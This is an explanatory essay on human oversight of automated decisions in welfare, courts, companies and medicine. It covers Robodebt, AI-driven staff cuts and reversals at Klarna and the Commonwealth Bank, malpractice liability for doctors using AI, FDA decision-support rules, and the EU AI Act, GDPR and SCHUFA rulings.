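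Judges tend to make the opposite mistake. Many American courts use *risk scores*, statistical estimates of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. Studies from several places found that judges often jailed defendants despite a recommendation to release them. Judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened racial gaps in who waited for trial in jail.

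Green's second objection follows from the first. If officials can't correct a faulty algorithm, a rule requiring them to oversee it permits the agency to use it but doesn't make it safer. The highest courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing, largely because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who made the final decision. Toro-Tobon and colleagues make much the same complaint about having doctors review medical AI.

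The evidence on race is the most convincing, because it compares people with the same score. The finding that judges jail too many people is harder to interpret. A judge may know something that the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. Even so, if the overseers reintroduce the bias that the score was meant to reduce, that counts against human oversight.

Green also cites a case in which oversight worked better. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault produced wrong scores for some families, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. The workers could check the score against the details of the report and the family's history.

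### The last person to appeal to

One reply to Green is that a poor human check may still be the only check. If nobody in an agency can change a decision, people with good reasons to contest it have nobody there to hear them. Ms C's debt fell by 88% because a member of staff eventually looked at her payslips. In Michigan, cases with some human involvement had about half the error rate of those with none. Where no human decides, people have to go to court, which most people on benefits can't afford.

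Appeals correct individual decisions, but they fix a faulty system only if somebody with authority over it has to act when the same mistake recurs. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a tribunal kept ruling for people who appealed, but the department went on sending letters to everyone else, and most of them never appealed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear path to review, publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and considering a public body to audit such systems.

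Green doesn't want to remove the human either. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval. This might have stopped Robodebt, since averaging would have been hard to defend in public. But the scheme had a written justification, which misled Cabinet. Green's proposal depends on outsiders having enough access to notice what an agency leaves out.

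Green writes mostly about the official who approves each output as it arrives, while the reply is about the official who can reopen a case when someone complains. The second official has a large advantage, because the person complaining usually brings information the software never had. A hospital or insurer that can afford only one should probably keep the second for decisions it can easily reverse. For a refused cancer treatment or a dangerous drug, a correction after the complaint may come too late.

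### Cutting staff before the AI is ready

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025. It shrank from about 102,000 employees to about 76,000, according to the June report of the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers inside the agency. That May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that better IT and the "AI boom" could help the agency collect more tax.

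With 26% fewer people and the same amount of work, each remaining employee has 35% more to do. AI would therefore have to cut the time an average task takes by 26% for the agency to get the same work done. Most of those who left accepted resignation offers made across the federal government, so the agency lost them before anyone had shown that software could do their jobs. The 2025 filing season went well, but most of the people who left had stayed until it was over, and the advocate warned about the next one.

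The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. It also expanded the use of an AI agent on its national phone line, and later reported much shorter waits. Shorter waits help pensioners with simple questions, but the queue also gets shorter when callers give up on the software. The agency would need to follow up a sample of callers to find out whether they got what they needed.

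Neither agency has been scrutinised nearly as closely as Robodebt was. A royal commission reported on Robodebt eight years after the scheme began, so good evidence on the 2025 cuts may not be available for years.

### Companies that changed their minds

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot". Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the bank reversed the decision the next month. The bank said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, and let staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving within the bank and leaving. The Finance Sector Union had taken the bank to Australia's employment tribunal, so the bank may have been responding to pressure as well as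 to its own figures.

The bank's figures seemed too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It had credited the bot with reducing calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*. If a call takes ten minutes, that is about 333 hours, or a week's work for about nine people. To account for 45 jobs, each call would have had to take about 50 minutes. A bot is also most likely to take over simple calls, which leaves staff with longer and harder ones.

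In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

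Klarna kept the assistant, although news reports often present this as a failure of AI. Later in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna reported these figures during a period when it was selling shares to the public, so they deserve some suspicion. If they are roughly right, Klarna successfully automated most of this work but went too far in automating the rest.

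It is hard to say how common such reversals are. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software, 39% of business leaders said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies, which is about one in five of all the leaders surveyed. But regretting some of the redundancies is different from reversing them, and Orgvue has an interest in persuading companies that they plan badly. In early 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, but this can't yet count as evidence.

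Companies have one advantage over the governments in these cases, which is that they find out sooner when customers are unhappy. A bank customer who can't reach anyone may complain loudly or switch banks, and the bank notices within weeks. The people who received Robodebt letters had no other welfare department to go to. Patients are often somewhere in between. They may be able to change hospital, but seldom during treatment, and most Americans insured through their job can't easily change insurer.

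### When replacing staff works

Some replacements have worked well enough that people have forgotten the jobs existed. In the early twentieth century, American telephone operators connected calls by hand, and AT&T was one of the country's largest employers of women. It then replaced most of its operators with mechanical switches, city by city. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that young women who entered the workforce afterwards got other jobs, such as in offices and restaurants, at about the same rate as before. Many of the operators who lost their jobs did worse, and ten years later they were less likely to be working.

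Even Robodebt's basic idea, checking benefits against pay records, can work with the right data. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, and since December 2020 the benefits agency has used those reports to fill in people's earnings. The software no longer has to estimate what someone earned each fortnight, and people can correct a figure before it affects their payment.

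In both of these cases, the person affected can usually see a mistake straight away and fix it easily. A caller who reaches the wrong number knows within seconds and can dial again. The same is true of some medical work, such as booking appointments, where a patient will usually notice a wrong date. But a woman whose mammogram the software wrongly clears has no reason to question the result.

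## Who is responsible for a wrong decision, and what does the law require?

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to a busy emergency department at night with nausea and a tight chest. Following the department's guideline, the junior doctor uses an AI tool. It reads the report of her heart tracing and her first blood test, and suggests acid reflux. The doctor agrees and sends her home. She was having a heart attack, and the delay leaves her with permanent damage.

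In Britain or the United States, a patient harmed by a wrong decision can usually get compensation only by showing that somebody was legally responsible. She could sue the doctor, the hospital or the AI tool's developer, but each can blame another.

### The doctor, the hospital and the developer

To win a malpractice claim against the doctor, the patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused the harm. In England a doctor meets the standard if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and had a logical basis for it. In the United States a jury usually decides what a reasonable physician would have done, after hearing each side's medical experts. The AI's advice is a weak defence if every competent emergency doctor would have repeated the blood test, but the patient may well lose if many would have trusted the tool.

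Holm and colleagues point out that the more accurate a tool is, the more reasonable it is to follow it, and the harder it becomes to prove negligence when it is wrong. Suppose that doctors alone miss 20 heart attacks a year, and that ten of those patients can prove negligence. A good AI tool cuts the misses to ten, but only one is obvious enough for the patient to win. The hospital now harms half as many patients, but nine go without compensation, compared with ten before.

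The hospital can be liable as the doctor's employer, or directly for running an unsafe system of care. The direct claim fits this case better, because the hospital chose the tool, told staff to use it and decided how many patients each doctor would see. Holm and colleagues add that a hospital could be at fault for keeping an outdated tool when a more accurate one was available and affordable. But a hospital that can show the tool made fewer errors than its doctors has a strong defence for buying it.

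The developer is the hardest party to sue. A negligence claim requires showing that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the model gave its answer. Product liability doesn't require carelessness, but the patient has to show that the product was defective, and a single wrong answer doesn't prove that. If two tools each detect 97% of heart attacks but miss different patients, one isn't defective just because the other caught a case it missed.

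A systematic error gives the patient a better claim. Holm and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had routinely sent such patients to intensive care, where they did well, and the model learned that they did well but not that intensive care was the reason. If the heart attack tool missed women more often because its training data contained too few of them, the patient could argue that this was a defect.

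Even then, some courts don't count software as a product, and some product laws mainly protect the buyer, here the hospital. British law also excuses a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. And in some jurisdictions the developer can argue that a *learned intermediary*, a professional who stood between the product and the patient, was responsible for deciding how to use it. This defence is much stronger if the developer sold the tool as advisory.

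Developers can also try to settle liability by contract. The maker of the autonomous eye test accepts liability for its errors, while Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, as Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports.

### Blame for following the AI and for overriding it

Now suppose the tool had correctly warned of a heart attack and the doctor had disagreed. The patient suffers the same harm, but the doctor has to explain why she ignored the warning. So she can be sued for overriding correct advice as well as for following wrong advice. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist expected doctors to take the blame even when they had trusted the machine, because they were supposed to be overseeing it.

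Experiments suggest that jurors treat the two mistakes differently. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. These are the results for a missed brain bleed:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
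|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

If the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, that gave the radiologist little protection unless jurors knew the AI could be wrong. Disagreeing with the AI when it was right left the radiologist in a much worse position than having no AI.

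Two related experiments cover treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked Americans about a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the views of German physicians matter more than those of the public.

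| What the doctor gave | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

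In ratings from 2020, Americans judged a doctor who followed an AI's advice to give five times the usual dose slightly more favourably than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. These ratings don't support legal scholars' earlier worry that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual advice from an AI.

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's agreement. That agreement raised American participants' ratings by 1.22 points in 2020, for either dose, but by only 0.42 points in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the effect is about a third as large. The difference may not reflect a change in attitudes, because the two studies recruited people through different companies. It is still a reason not to treat the 2020 figures as a measure of what American jurors think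 today.

All these participants read a short case alone, without hearing opposing experts or arguing with other jurors. Most real claims settle before trial, but lawyers settle partly based on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can affect those cases too.

Lawsuits also distort the record of doctors' disagreements with AI, because courts see only the overrides that went badly. If a doctor overrides a wrong recommendation and the patient does well, nobody sues. A doctor who wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to agree with the AI, or at least to order another test whenever it raises an alarm. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, says that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

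Changing how doctors work may be part of the remedy. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty if she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer but should reduce liability. If the hospital won't pay for that extra time, the radiologist's conduct looks worse, rather than the hospital's.

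### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame, even if they had little control over what it did. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

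One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and received much of the early blame. They did make mistakes, but other people had designed the panel that misled them.

The junior doctor is in a similar position. Her name is on the discharge form, while the people who chose the tool, wrote the guideline and set the staffing levels may not appear in the patient's record.

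The juror experiments fit this idea only partly. Participants were somewhat more forgiving of doctors who had followed the AI, and harshest towards those who had overruled it when it was right. But they could judge only the doctor, so the experiments can't show how a jury would divide the blame if the hospital and the developer were also on trial.

A person can be a crumple zone and still deserve some blame. If the doctor ignored a plainly abnormal blood result, the hospital's faults don't excuse her. Elish's idea is most useful as a reason to look at how much control each person had before deciding who should pay.

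### Compensation without proving fault

Holm and colleagues propose avoiding much of this dispute through *no-fault compensation*, in which a fund pays a patient if her care had an unexpected and harmful result. She doesn't have to find out whether the data, the model, the doctor or the hospital was to blame.

New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974, and Sweden and Denmark have their own. New Zealanders injured by treatment can't sue for damages. Instead, a public body gathers the evidence and decides the claim, and the patient can appeal. Between 1992 and 2005, patients had to show a medical error. After the country dropped this requirement, more people got compensation and the cost rose.

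For AI, Holm and colleagues suggest a fund paid for by the state, by developers or by both. The fund could then take over the patient's right to sue a developer whose design had caused the harm. With lawyers and data from many claims, it would be much better placed to sue than one injured patient, and it might also notice if 40 similar claims involved the same tool.

The usual objection is that the scheme would cost more, because more people would qualify. It would still have to decide what counts as an unexpected harm. A heart attack damages the heart even with perfect care, so the fund would have to estimate how much of the patient's injury came from the delay.

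A more serious worry is that hospitals have less reason to be careful if compensation doesn't depend on fault. If every hospital pays the same into the fund, one that halves its review time saves money while the others share the cost of the extra injuries. Charging hospitals and developers more when their tools lead to more claims would restore some of that incentive. It wouldn't punish individual doctors for disagreeing with the AI, which is a large advantage over the present system.

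### When advice escapes American device rules

Compensation comes after an injury. Device regulation is meant to prevent one, and in the United States a tool that only advises can escape it altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the waveform of a heart tracing.
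2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, or makes recommendations to them, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The guidance doesn't bind companies, but it indicates when the agency is likely to act.

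The tool in the heart attack case is a device under this guidance. One FDA (2026) example is almost identical software, which uses heart-tracing reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The software gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision, and the FDA considers a hurried clinician unlikely to have time to review the reasons for it. The FDA also cites automation bias as part of its explanation. Sepsis alarms are devices for the same reasons.

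Small differences in what software does can determine whether the FDA enforces its device rules. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce them against software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results to produce a list of possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely.

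A company could therefore sell a general diagnostic assistant for routine appointments without FDA review. If a doctor then used it at night on a patient with chest pain, it could give the same wrong answer as the regulated tool. The exemption depends on the software's intended use, which the company largely establishes through design, labels and marketing. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns investors that a single marketing claim can change how a product is regulated even when the technology stays the same. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) advises companies to offer "options rather than commands".

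The rules were stricter before January. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one answer instead of a list. It now says it won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that such software still fails the legal test, so the FDA could later decide to enforce the rules. The agency made these changes without asking for public comment, and Gonzalez and Newberger question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

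A developer that avoids FDA review can still be sued, and it may also lose a defence. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that makers of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review are shielded from many claims under state law. But a company that never had to prove its tool was safe has saved a great deal of money, and it can still argue in court that the doctor made the decision.

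### The case for lighter duties

There are good reasons not to regulate all advisory software as strictly as a pacemaker. Doctors have always used textbooks, guidelines and drug-interaction lists that no regulator approved, and software that finds the same information faster isn't obviously more dangerous. If a doctor can see why the software recommends something, she can catch some of its mistakes. Making every small developer pay for clinical studies could keep useful tools off the market, leaving patients exposed to errors those tools might have prevented.

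Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the Senate health committee's chairman, argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute and had held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger, despite their worries about safety, agree that the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software.

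The argument depends on doctors being able to check the advice. They can verify a reminder that a patient is allergic to penicillin in seconds, but an LLM's diagnosis is harder to check. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology system, could read the passages behind its answers, which is roughly what the fourth condition calls for, but they stopped only about a third of its errors. That doctors can review a recommendation is weak evidence that they will catch its errors, so the relief is easier to justify for simple reminders than for open-ended diagnosis.

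The FDA is considering another approach for generative AI and published a discussion paper in August to seek comments (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A developer would first test the device's knowledge and safety, then show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports judging risk this way but warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The discussion paper doesn't commit the FDA to anything or replace the January guidance.

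### State laws on who may decide

American states license doctors and therapists, and some have begun to bar AI from taking over certain of their tasks. One of the strictest laws is Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025. The law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

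The ban on therapeutic conversation is easy to apply because it holds however carefully anyone supervises the chatbot. The rule on treatment plans is easier to evade. The act sets no minimum standard for a review, so a therapist who approves 30 plans in five minutes has arguably reviewed them.

The Illinois act covers only therapy, so it wouldn't help the woman with the missed heart attack. A more permissive Texas law, which took effect in September 2025, lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they stay within their licence, tell the patient, and review the records the AI creates. Other states regulate insurers' denials. Utah, by contrast, has waived some of its rules for companies that want to test autonomous AI.

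### The European Union's rules

In the EU, calling a tool an adviser does less to reduce the legal requirements it must meet. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs certification by an outside body, even if a doctor makes the final decision.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

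These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). A hospital that installs a heart attack tool in 2026 may therefore use it for well over a year before it has to meet these duties.

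Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the rules are tighter for health data. The official guidance on meaningful human involvement that Holm and colleagues cite extends this right to decisions about access to health services.

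In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of this rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the score to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided the rule by leaving the last step to the bank, and the bank might have been unable to explain the score.

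This comes close to treating a de facto decision as a decision. By the same reasoning, an insurer that nearly always ended nursing home care on the day a tool predicted would struggle to claim that its staff had made the decision. But the judgment concerned credit, and it is uncertain how far it extends to medicine. Hospitals often run the software themselves, so the legal duty might fall on them rather than the developer. The right to ask for a human decision is also more useful to someone refused an operation than to a patient who doesn't know that their reassuring diagnosis is wrong.

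A patient's best new protection may be the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and protects any injured person, regardless of who bought the software. A court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient can show that a defect is likely. These rules remove or reduce several of the obstacles that Holm and colleagues identified, but they don't apply in Britain, which has left the EU.

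### A signature or real influence

The laws differ in how closely they examine the human's part.

| Rule | What matters about the human | Could a hasty approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| US device exemption | Whether the software is intended to let a professional review its basis | Yes, because the professional's actual conduct isn't part of the test |
| Illinois act, for treatment plans | Whether a licensed professional reviewed and approved the plan | Possibly, because the act doesn't define an adequate review |
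| AI Act, from 2027 and 2028 | Whether overseers have the understanding, authority and means to intervene | Less easily, though the act sets no minimum review time |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a human was meaningfully involved | No, if regulators follow the official guidance |
| SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the decision-maker relied on the score | No, if the score almost always settled the matter |

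Signature rules are practical because a hospital can easily tell whether it has complied and a regulator can check. They make most sense for decisions where the professional already has time and knows the patient. If an organisation hurries reviewers to save money, a signature may show only who will be blamed for a mistake.

Testing whether a doctor really influenced a decision is harder. A court would need records of how long the doctor spent on it, what information they had and whether they overruled the AI. A hospital could keep most of these records automatically. But an organisation could make its doctors look influential by encouraging them to overrule good advice, so a regulator would have to check whether the overrides were right.
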